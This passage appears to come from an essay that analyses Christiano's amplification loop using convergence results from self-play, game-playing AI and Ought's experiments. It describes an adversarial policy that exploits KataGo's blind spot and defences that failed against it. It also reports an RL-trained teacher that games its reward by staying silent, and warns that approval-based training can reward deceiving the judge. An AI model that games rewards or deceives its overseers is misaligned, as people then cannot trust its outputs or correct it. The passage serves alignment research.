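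In this argument, the reward defines which policy is best. It also supplies a quantity that can only go up, which prevents the loop from cycling through the same policies. The theorem does not protect against a badly chosen reward.

A similar result holds for two-player games. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) describes a method that updates the value of every position from the values of the positions one move later. After one round, the values are right for positions one move from the end, and after two rounds, for positions two moves from the end. If a game lasts at most $h$ moves, all the values are right after at most $h$ rounds. But each round has to cover every possible position, which is impossible in Go.

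### Improvement with errors

A program for a large problem has to estimate values and can't always find the best action. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in its estimate of a policy's value, and let $\delta$ be the most it can lose by choosing an action other than the one its estimates favour. The policies may then keep changing forever, but there is a limit to how bad they can be. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the classical bound on the long-run loss compared with the best policy:

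$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 1.8 and the maximum total is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198, which is more than the maximum total of 100, so it guarantees nothing. An agent that plans further ahead therefore needs far more accurate estimates to get the same guarantee.

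The bound becomes easier to understand if one follows a single round. Wrong estimates can make a poor action look better by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and a good one look worse by the same amount, so a choice can cost $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The new policy may repeat this mistake at every step, which multiplies the cost by $1/(1-\gamma)$. Part of the old policy's loss also carries over, but one step of looking ahead reduces it by the factor $\gamma$. If $L$ is the largest loss before the round and $L'$ the largest loss after it, then

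$$L' \le \gamma L + \frac{\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, each round removes a tenth of the old loss and adds at most 0.18. These amounts balance at a loss of 1.8. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each round removes only a hundredth and can add up to 1.98.

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that this bound is tight, meaning the loop can lose this much in the worst case. It also shows that policies which change their rule over time can have a much better guarantee. But on most problems the loop does better than the worst case. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method as stable although "not convergent", and reports that a few rounds often achieve most of the eventual improvement.

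Murthy and colleagues wanted a bound that remains useful when the distant future counts fully. They measure the average reward per step and assume that every policy spends at least a share $g$ of its time in each situation. Their long-run bound is $((1+g)\delta + 2\varepsilon)/g$, which goes to zero as the errors do. But the shares add up to 1, so with 1,000 situations $g$ can't exceed 0.001. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 then gives a bound of at least 20 per step, when no step can earn more than 1. The result also assumes that the agent can always return to every situation, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes.

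### How search helps

Looking further ahead makes errors in the value estimates matter less, because discounting has shrunk them by the time they affect the choice. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound for policy iteration that looks $h$ steps ahead. If the search is exact and the evaluation error stays at $\varepsilon$, the long-run loss is at most

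$$\frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}$$

With $h = 1$ this is the earlier bound. For an error of 0.01, deeper search makes a large difference:

| Discount factor | Highest possible total | Bound at 1 step | Bound at 10 steps | Bound at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 19 | 3.1 |

But with ten options at every step, an exact search ten steps deep has to consider ten billion sequences. Practical programs examine only a small selection of these, so the bound doesn't apply to such programs as it stands.

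Whether the loop settles also depends on how a program uses its search results. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that use the search to improve the policy but otherwise ignore the values it finds near the starting position. This procedure generally isn't a *contraction*, an update that brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, and it isn't guaranteed to converge. The researchers propose using the return along the best path found to correct the estimates for the positions just after the starting one. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a search of depth $h$, each update then multiplies errors by at most $\gamma^h$, which is 0.59 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and five steps.

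A program can succeed without a guarantee. Boige and colleagues tested a method that theory gives good reason to distrust. It trains a network's value estimates on the network's own estimates one move later. It uses no tree search and makes random moves to explore. They compared it with their version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and a small Hex board, using solvers that play both games perfectly. None of the 20 runs on either game diverged, and the learned values were more accurate than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move in training. Against the 512-simulation AlphaZero, the simple method narrowly lost at Connect Four, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, but won at Hex with +0.38.

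Boige and colleagues hypothesize that turn-taking explains the stability. An estimate that is too high for one player is too low for the other, so errors may partly cancel as they pass from move to move. They haven't tested the method on chess or full-size Go. If the explanation is right, board games tolerate these errors unusually well. In an amplification loop, the copies all help with the same answer, so errors wouldn't change sign.

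### The policy that AlphaZero's search aims for

AlphaZero's search doesn't switch entirely to the move that looks best, as policy iteration does. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, identified the problem that it approximately solves. The shares of visits come close to the move probabilities $y$ that maximise

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{y(a)}$$

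where $p$ contains the network's priors. The first sum favours moves that the search rates highly. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far $y$ has moved from the priors. The weight $\lambda$ falls roughly with the square root of the number of simulations, so the search relies more on the network when it is short and more on its own evaluations when it is long.

The earlier example had priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and visit shares of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the ideal solution makes the selection scores of all moves equal. With 1,600 simulations and the exploration constant set to 1, these shares are ideal if the estimated values of the second and third moves are 0.038 and 0.010 higher than the first move's. These advantages are tiny on a scale from −1 to +1, but they produce a large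 change in the policy after that many simulations. With the same evaluations and only 16 simulations, the ideal probabilities would be about 0.47, 0.34 and 0.20, close to the priors.

The solution has the form

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda\,p(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It leaves a policy unchanged if every move that the policy ever plays has the same evaluation. But a move with a prior of 0 keeps a probability of 0, even if it would win the game. This operator can therefore have many fixed points, including bad ones. A real network's priors are never exactly 0, but a very small prior can have nearly the same effect, because a search of limited length may never try the move.

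*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that a short search can make a policy worse. In its example, three moves have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and are worth 0, 0 and 1. Playing at random according to the priors earns 0.2 on average, but a search that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors so that it doesn't always examine the same moves, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement.

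Danihelka and colleagues solve this by drawing the moves to examine at random, according to their priors and without repetition. With two draws, the winning move is among them 49% of the time. The program then adds a term for each examined move's evaluation to the random score it used for the draw, and chooses the move with the highest total. Without that term, the program would follow the network's policy, and the term can only shift the choice towards a better move. The expected result is therefore at least 0.2, and up to 0.49 if the evaluations outweigh the random scores.

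The new method helped most when the search was small. On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules, failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move. With the new method, it learned reliably with two. On a full-size board with 400 simulations per move, MuZero already worked very well, and the new method matched or exceeded it. The guarantee assumes that the evaluations are correct, so the method solves the problem of examining too few moves but can still fail if the search misjudges them.

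### Fixed points without a reward

Without a reward, Christiano's loop has no quantity that is certain to rise from round to round. What remains is the condition for a fixed point:

$$X = \text{Amplify}^H(X)$$

The loop has settled when the network alone gives the same answers as the person gives with its help. HCH, the unlimited hierarchy of people consulting each other, satisfies this condition. Other policies may also satisfy it, depending on how the person divides the questions.

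Suppose every question has a level, and the person answers level 0 questions without the network's help and divides every other question only into questions at lower levels. Any two networks that satisfy the condition must then agree on level 0, since the person's answers there don't depend on the network. They must also agree on level 1, where the person combines only answers from level 0, and so on for every level. So there is exactly one fixed point, and with perfect copying the loop reaches it after as many rounds as there are levels. Permutation powering works like this, and so does solving a game backwards from its final positions.

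In the shortest-path task of the 2018 experiments, by contrast, $H$ asks $X$ the same question that $H$ is trying to answer. $H$ then compares $X$'s suggestion with an alternative, either from $X$ again or from a random neighbour.

Suppose the distances that $X$ reports are correct and $H$ chooses between the two sources with equal probability. Let $p$ be the chance that $X$ suggests a good first step, and $r$ the chance that a random neighbour is one. $H$ gets a bad result only if both suggestions are bad, so the new chance $p'$ satisfies

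$$1-p' = (1-p)\left(1-\frac{p+r}{2}\right)$$

If half the neighbours are good, a network that starts with no good suggestions improves to 25%, 53%, 77% and 92% good suggestions over four rounds. The only fixed point is $p = 1$. If $H$ always asked $X$ for the alternative, the equation would be $1-p' = (1-p)^2$, and $p = 0$ would also be a fixed point, so a network that never suggested a good step would never improve. Any small chance of a good suggestion would still roughly double each round, as long as $X$'s answers varied. If $X$ always gave the same answer to the same question, asking again would change nothing, so every wrong answer would be stable.

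So the random neighbour matters a lot, because it introduces options that the network doesn't already propose, much as noise in the priors does for AlphaZero. The lookups, which give $H$ the neighbours of each point, keep these options valid.

Questions about what people want can easily become circular. A person might decide whether a transit plan is fair by asking whether the residents would accept it, and decide whether they would accept it by asking whether it is fair. Answering yes to both questions is consistent, and so is answering no to both. The loop would keep whichever pair of answers it started with, so its stability would not be evidence that those answers were right.

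Some loops never settle on a single answer. Suppose a person asks $X$ which of two restaurants to choose, then recommends the other one because the first will be full. Each round reverses the previous recommendation. The only fixed point is a network that picks each restaurant half the time. Averaging over recent versions of the network can reduce these swings. Christiano and colleagues generated training answers with a running average of $X$ over about 1,000 training batches, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

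A designer could also enforce a single fixed point by giving each question a budget that shrinks with every subquestion. When the budget runs out, the person has to answer without help. This removes the circularity, but it makes the final result depend on how good those unaided answers are.

### Whether errors shrink or grow

Even if there is only one fixed point and it is a good one, imperfect copying keeps pushing the network away from it. A simple model shows what it takes to stay close. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $e$ be the share of people's intent that the network has lost, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Amplification multiplies the existing loss by $c$, and copying adds a new loss $d$:

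$$e' = c\,e + d$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.02$, the loss rises from 0 to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.035, and eventually settles at 0.04. With $c = 1.1$ and the same $d$, the loss passes 1 after about 19 rounds, at which point none of the original intent is left.

The inequality for approximate policy iteration has the same form, with $\gamma$ in place of $c$, and old errors shrink because discounting keeps $\gamma$ below 1. Nobody has proved anything comparable for amplification, and Christiano and his critics disagree largely about whether $c$ is below 1. His basin of attraction argument amounts to claiming that $c$ is below 1 as long as $e$ is small. Yudkowsky and Gillen expect some faults to survive or grow because nobody can see them.

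A $c$ below 1 isn't always enough. The loss settles at $d/(1-c)$, so with $c = 0.99$ and $d = 0.02$ it passes 1 after 69 rounds and eventually settles at 2. Careful copying therefore matters most when the person corrects only a small part of the loss each round.

Different faults also have different values of $c$. The person soon corrects an assistant's habit of scheduling meetings too early, but a habit of leaving out unwelcome facts may carry over in full, or do more harm by hiding other faults. Suppose that visible faults start at 0.1 and halve every round, while hidden faults start at 0.001 and grow by 10% every round. Without new copying errors, the total falls for eight rounds, from 0.101 to about 0.0025. It then rises and passes its starting level after 49 rounds, but an experiment that lasted only a few rounds would show steady improvement.

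In the 2018 tasks, $c$ depends on how the person uses the network's answers. In permutation powering, $H$ combines two of $X$'s answers, and normally both have to be right. If $X$ makes independent mistakes on a small share $e$ of the questions at one level, the amplified answers at the next level are wrong about $2e$ of the time, so $c$ is about 2. If copying also spoiled 1% of the answers at each level, the error rates over the five levels up to $\sigma^{63}$ would be 1%, 3%, 7%, 14% and 27%. Christiano and colleagues report only a slight loss of accuracy between the network at one level and the amplified system at the next, so their networks either copied more accurately than this or corrected some of the mistakes. Errors in this task also stop growing at the fifth level, whereas open-ended work has no highest level.

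In the shortest-path task, $H$ compares two suggestions and keeps the better one. When half the neighbours are good and $X$ is already nearly always right, the formula above implies that each round cuts the share of bad first steps to about a quarter of its previous value, so $c$ is about 0.25. Choosing the best of several answers reduces errors, unlike combining answers that all have to be right, which increases them. But choosing only helps if the person can tell which answer is best, and this is hardest to ensure when the question is whether the network is serving people's intent.

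### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play, using tree search and a value function, like AlphaZero. It is superhuman, and the rules of Go provide a perfect signal from outside the training loop, so it is a favourable test of how close such a loop gets to the best policy.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman, but it loses to human amateurs. Its most successful strategy is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then capture the whole ring. The same strategy worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

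A perfect player can't have such a weakness. Go has no draws under the usual scoring rules, so a perfect player always wins with one colour. If it played each colour half the time, no opponent could win more than half the games. KataGo's loop had therefore stopped far short of the policy that exact improvement would reach, although its results against ordinary opponents gave little sign of this.

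The outcome of a game can correct a wrong evaluation only if the position comes up in training. In self-play, KataGo's opponent has the same habits and blind spot, so neither side is likely to try the ring attack. Boige and colleagues describe this problem more generally. A learned value function improves only on the kinds of position in its training data, and a narrow selection may miss important ones. A network can therefore be nearly settled on the positions it usually encounters and still be badly wrong on others.

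Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made positions that contained the ring pattern, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and using a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples but not to recognise in general when a ring is in danger.

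KataGo played to win throughout, so these results concern its ability, not its intent. They still count against the hope that more rounds of self-improvement will remove all serious faults. Christiano considered adversarial training his most plausible protection against rare disasters, but several rounds of it left KataGo open to new attacks.

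## Does self-play arrive at what people want when there are many good ways to play?

KataGo's blind spot was a failure to play Go well enough. If training had removed every such fault, the program could have faced any opponent without knowing anything about them. This is because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Most things people do together aren't zero-sum.

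An *equilibrium* is a combination of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria, $(A,B)$ and $(A',B')$, and let $u$ be the first player's expected result. $A$ is a best reply to $B$, so switching to $A'$ can't raise $u$. The second player wants $u$ to be low, and $B'$ is a best reply to $A'$, so $B$ can't do more damage to $A'$ than $B'$ does. Together:

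$$u(A,B) \ge u(A',B) \ge u(A',B')$$

Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so both lead to the same result. No opponent can push $A'$ below that result, because $B'$ is the most damaging reply to it. Every equilibrium policy has the same guarantee, so it makes no difference which one self-play finds.

If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching, and the same is true if everyone drives on the right. Self-play could find either policy, and nothing in the payoffs favours the one that local people use. But a driver perfectly trained to keep left will crash into one trained to keep right. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that even unlimited computing power wouldn't solve this problem. It gives the example of agents that invent a way of communicating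 from scratch, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Hints that strangers misread

*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its training partner. Two agents trained separately will choose the same lever only a ninth of the time, so they score 0.11 on average. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play rejects it because an agent gets a higher reward from the others with its training partner.

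Their remedy, *other-play*, changes what training maximises. Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the average score of two policies together, and let $\phi$ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, while other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))$$

which is the average over random relabellings of the partner's policy. Any of the nine levers now earns only 0.11 in training too, so the agent learns to choose the tenth.

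Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can play a card, discard one, or give a hint by telling a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. They aim to build five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends early after three wrong plays. Hints are limited, so good partners give them extra meanings.

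The researchers trained twelve agents with each method. Ordinary self-play agents scored 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with separately trained agents. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which shuffled the colours, raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.32. Adding a task in which the agents also predicted whether each card was playable raised it to 22.07. Scores with training partners stayed at about 24 throughout, so the problem was not visible in them. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports that 30 self-play runs in a much smaller version of the game also split between incompatible conventions.

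Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and made three wrong plays in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so a high score with similar agents is evidently a weak guide to how well an agent will play with people.

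Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices that its relabellings cover. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with it tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and the partner often plays the card without knowing its colour. A convention based on colour is also possible, but agents learned it only when given extra reward for colour hints. Shuffling the colours can't show an agent which of these conventions its next partner uses.

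*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured human and machine conventions on the same scale. It calculated how often plays would fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then subtracted how often they actually failed. The difference was 26 percentage points for people and 22 for the most advanced of five levels of agent, each trained to read more into hints than the level below. People and this agent differed most on hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch. For cards played right after a colour hint to a different card, the difference was 61 points for people and 14 for the agent.

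Yet this agent averaged 24.16 points, while the human games averaged 18.52. An agent can therefore outscore people without learning a kind of hint they rely on. The people in this study belonged to an online community that publishes and teaches its own conventions, so their hints might also confuse a family playing at home.

### Diplomacy without human examples

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Players can use their units to support each other's moves, and can rarely win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to propose and recognise alliances through their moves. A support order works only if it matches the other player's move exactly, so two allies who each expect the other to lead the attack will achieve nothing.

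Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where the zero-sum guarantee applies. DORA scored 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

DORA, an agent trained with this method, played the seven-player game, in which equally good players average a score of one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORA agents scored only 1.1%. DORA had learned to play extremely well among its own copies, but this didn't carry over to players with human habits.

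The researchers also trained a second DORA agent from a different random start. Each agent scored only 3% to 8% when playing against six copies of the other. This makes it unlikely that DORA had found the one correct way to play and people hadn't caught up. The rules and training method were the same for both runs, so chance decided which style each arrived at.

### Search anchored to human play

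One way to choose among many equilibria is to penalise an agent for moving away from human behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their version of this piKL. It starts with a network trained to imitate human players, which gives action $a$ the probability $\tau(a)$. If $u(a)$ is the action's estimated payoff, the search looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

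$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) - \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the human policy, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search holds on to that policy. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose an action with payoff 0 with probability 0.8 and an action with payoff 1 with probability 0.2. The human odds for the better action are 1 to 4. At $\lambda = 1$ the rule multiplies these odds by $e$, or about 2.7, which gives the better action a probability of 0.40. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it multiplies them by $e^5$, or about 148, and the probability rises to 0.97. With a very large $\lambda$ the agent imitates people, which is also the behavior SPIN converges to. In a game with several players, the payoffs depend on what everyone else does, so piKL simulates many rounds of choices and updates $u$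 as it goes.

AlphaZero's search also stays close to a starting policy, but that policy is its own network, which changes after every round. If the agent in the example used its new policy as the anchor each time, then even at $\lambda = 1$ the probability of the better action would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.65, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over five rounds. That would take it as far from human behaviour as one round at $\lambda = 0.2$. To prevent this drift, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the same human policy as the anchor throughout training in Hanabi.

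In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that search with a moderately strong anchor ($\lambda = 0.1$) predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. Search with a weaker anchor ($\lambda = 0.001$) scored slightly higher than search without one and predicted human moves slightly better. So a light anchor did not weaken play in this game, but a heavier one limited how much search could improve it.

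Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 agent, Diplodocus, combined piKL with self-play. During training, it models some players as staying close to human habits and others as searching harder for a good result. It computes how such players would respond to each other, then chooses its own move with a very weak anchor to human play. The human data therefore influence it mainly through its predictions of other players.

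The team tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents against 62 people in 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The table also gives scores from games among programs, some of which used human data in other ways.

| Agent | Use of human data | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
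| DNVI | Starting point for self-play | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed source of candidate moves in training | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout self-play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker anchor throughout self-play | 29% | 26% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-Low ranked third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error among people are about 4 points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. But DORA's low score is hard to explain by chance. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

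DNVI's self-play began with networks trained on human games, but its moves became less like human ones as training went on. This suggests that starting from human behaviour isn't enough to keep play human-like. The same drift could happen in Christiano's loop, which also begins by imitating a person, although the person takes part in every round, which gives it some protection.

### When the anchor is only a model of people

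An agent like Diplodocus has only a network's estimate of what people do. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the network gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and its payoff is 1 higher than the alternatives'. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the rule multiplies the action's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the agent takes that action 96% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is a general weakness of anchoring to a learned model. They consider an ideal imitator that keeps every explanation consistent with its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that a person will carry on behaving as before. Another is that the person will do so until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both predict the same actions until the event, so no amount of data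 from before it can show which is right. The imitator must therefore give the second explanation some probability, and an agent that seeks reward can exploit this.

Their main theorem is that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns almost the maximum reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. This limit depends on how long a program it takes to describe the event, the reward and the desired level of success, not on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

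To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive each student reply sounded. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats, where 10 nats is enough to reach behaviour that the original would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing at all. The student then said nothing either, which counted as a neutral reply and earned half a point, and many such exchanges fit into one conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few silences. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence.

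An automated judge preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89%. This was one artificial task with only a few training runs, and the harm was poor teaching. But it shows that a fairly tight anchor can permit behaviour that hardly any human teacher would display.

The success of Diplodocus doesn't refute this argument, because its reward was the game's own score, whereas Cohen and colleagues are concerned with rewards that only stand in for what people want.

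They also propose a remedy, in which the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, instead of averaging over the models. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cautious imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If one of the models is right, the anchored agent can never do something that the person would never do. Under the theory's assumptions, requests for help also become rare over time.

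This answers the objection in principle, but nobody knows how to build such an imitator at a practical size. The models in a small collection might all miss the same thing. Cohen and colleagues also accept that tying an agent to human behaviour in any way may limit how far it can surpass people. They hope for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, a lower level of performance than AlphaGo Zero achieved in Go.

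### Partners that have read the same books

Language models learn from human writing, so they might already share conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal.

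Showing Bob the animal always earns 5, while guessing earns 0 on average if he has no idea what the light means. But most leading models usually chose the light. Playing as Alice, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2, playing as Bob, took "on" to mean the dog and called this "the natural convention". Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Two much smaller models found the safe policy of showing Bob the animal. Results for newer models are mixed, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows Bob the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 does.

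The models did worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it switched the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Giving both players a short set of written principles about coordination led them to choose the safe option consistently. People can therefore supply some of what self-play lacks by agreeing on explicit rules, at least in simple games. Data on human behaviour would not have helped much here, because people have no convention for this light either.

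Players who meet repeatedly can adapt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or gain at the other's expense. Language models did as well as the best of 240 classic strategies and detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, but they adapted less well than people to changes in the game itself.

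People don't always behave as they would want an agent to behave, which limits what we can learn about their intent from human data. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a conquest game with private negotiations and non-binding deals. The people preferred simpler deals and were significantly less reliable partners than the models. They also bargained harder, accepting 56% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 68% for the models. An agent anchored to these players would learn to expect broken promises, which is useful, but it might also learn to break its own. The game's rules allow this, but whether an agent should do it on someone's behalf depends on what that person wants, which may differ between a game and a business negotiation.

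## Can hard work be divided into steps that a person can judge?

In Christiano's loop, a person divides the questions and combines the answers, so the method doesn't require inferring what people want from records of their behaviour. But Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can divide hard tasks into steps they can judge.

### What amplification needs

According to Christiano and colleagues, the key assumption is that a person can get several copies of the network to do better together than one copy does alone. The teamwork can be very inefficient, because the network can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, so the parts of a task can depend on each other. Christiano and colleagues expect organising the copies to be easier than running a human organisation, because training gives the copies no purpose except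 solving the problem in front of them.

The advantage has to recur in every round, and it has to be larger than the loss from copying. Let $g_n$ be the share by which the team outperforms a single copy in round $n$, and $\ell_n$ the share of the team's ability that copying loses. The network improves in that round only if

$$(1+g_n)(1-\ell_n) > 1$$

Suppose teamwork adds 10% to the network's capability each round, on whatever scale measures it. If copying is perfect, the network is almost 11 times as capable after 25 rounds. If copying loses 5% each round, the network is only three times as capable. If copying loses 10%, the network slowly gets worse.

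This condition is only about ability. To preserve intent, the person must also be able to assess every step that contributes to the answer. Without that requirement, a team that divides questions could in principle carry out any computation, given enough time. Ought (2018), a non-profit that tested Christiano's idea with human participants, described how its engineer Derek Elkins built a question-answering system that evaluates expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any program. After Elkins had worked through two short expressions by hand, the system could evaluate all others automatically. A team could therefore run programs that none of its members understand, which was Yudkowsky's worry about systems built from well-meaning parts. It is still unclear how far a team can get while people understand the steps.

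### People who each saw a fragment

In Ought's first group tests, seven to ten people at a time answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw one question or subquestion, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or divide it further. A question that takes one reader 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long. The sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished few questions. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the tests probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

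Ought also ran a relay, in which each player worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone new. A website checked the final answers. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report that 103 volunteers attempted 40 problems in about 48 hours of work and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The comparison is loose because five or fewer people worked on 15 of the problems, and some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either.

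On one problem, a single wrong line of code went uncorrected through a chain of 41 players. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to separate out, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. This is discouraging for oversight, since much of an overseer's work is finding mistakes. A programmer who reads a whole program may also notice, without looking for it, a fault they have seen elsewhere, but someone who sees only a subquestion can contribute such knowledge only if another person thinks to ask.

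From March 2019, Ought had participants judge finished answers piece by piece, instead of dividing up the work of producing them. Interesting tasks had turned out to need extremely large trees of subquestions, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) adds that such judgements can serve as a reward for a network that can't imitate people exactly. Using them this way moves training from imitation towards approval, which can reward the network for fooling the person judging it.

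In these tests, a judge had to decide what a music review said while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. Neither expert could invent quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions. A different judge then had to decide which expert had answered each one honestly, and could ask more questions if necessary. One resulting tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months. Ought said it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

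Ought (2020) then tried much smaller arguments. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

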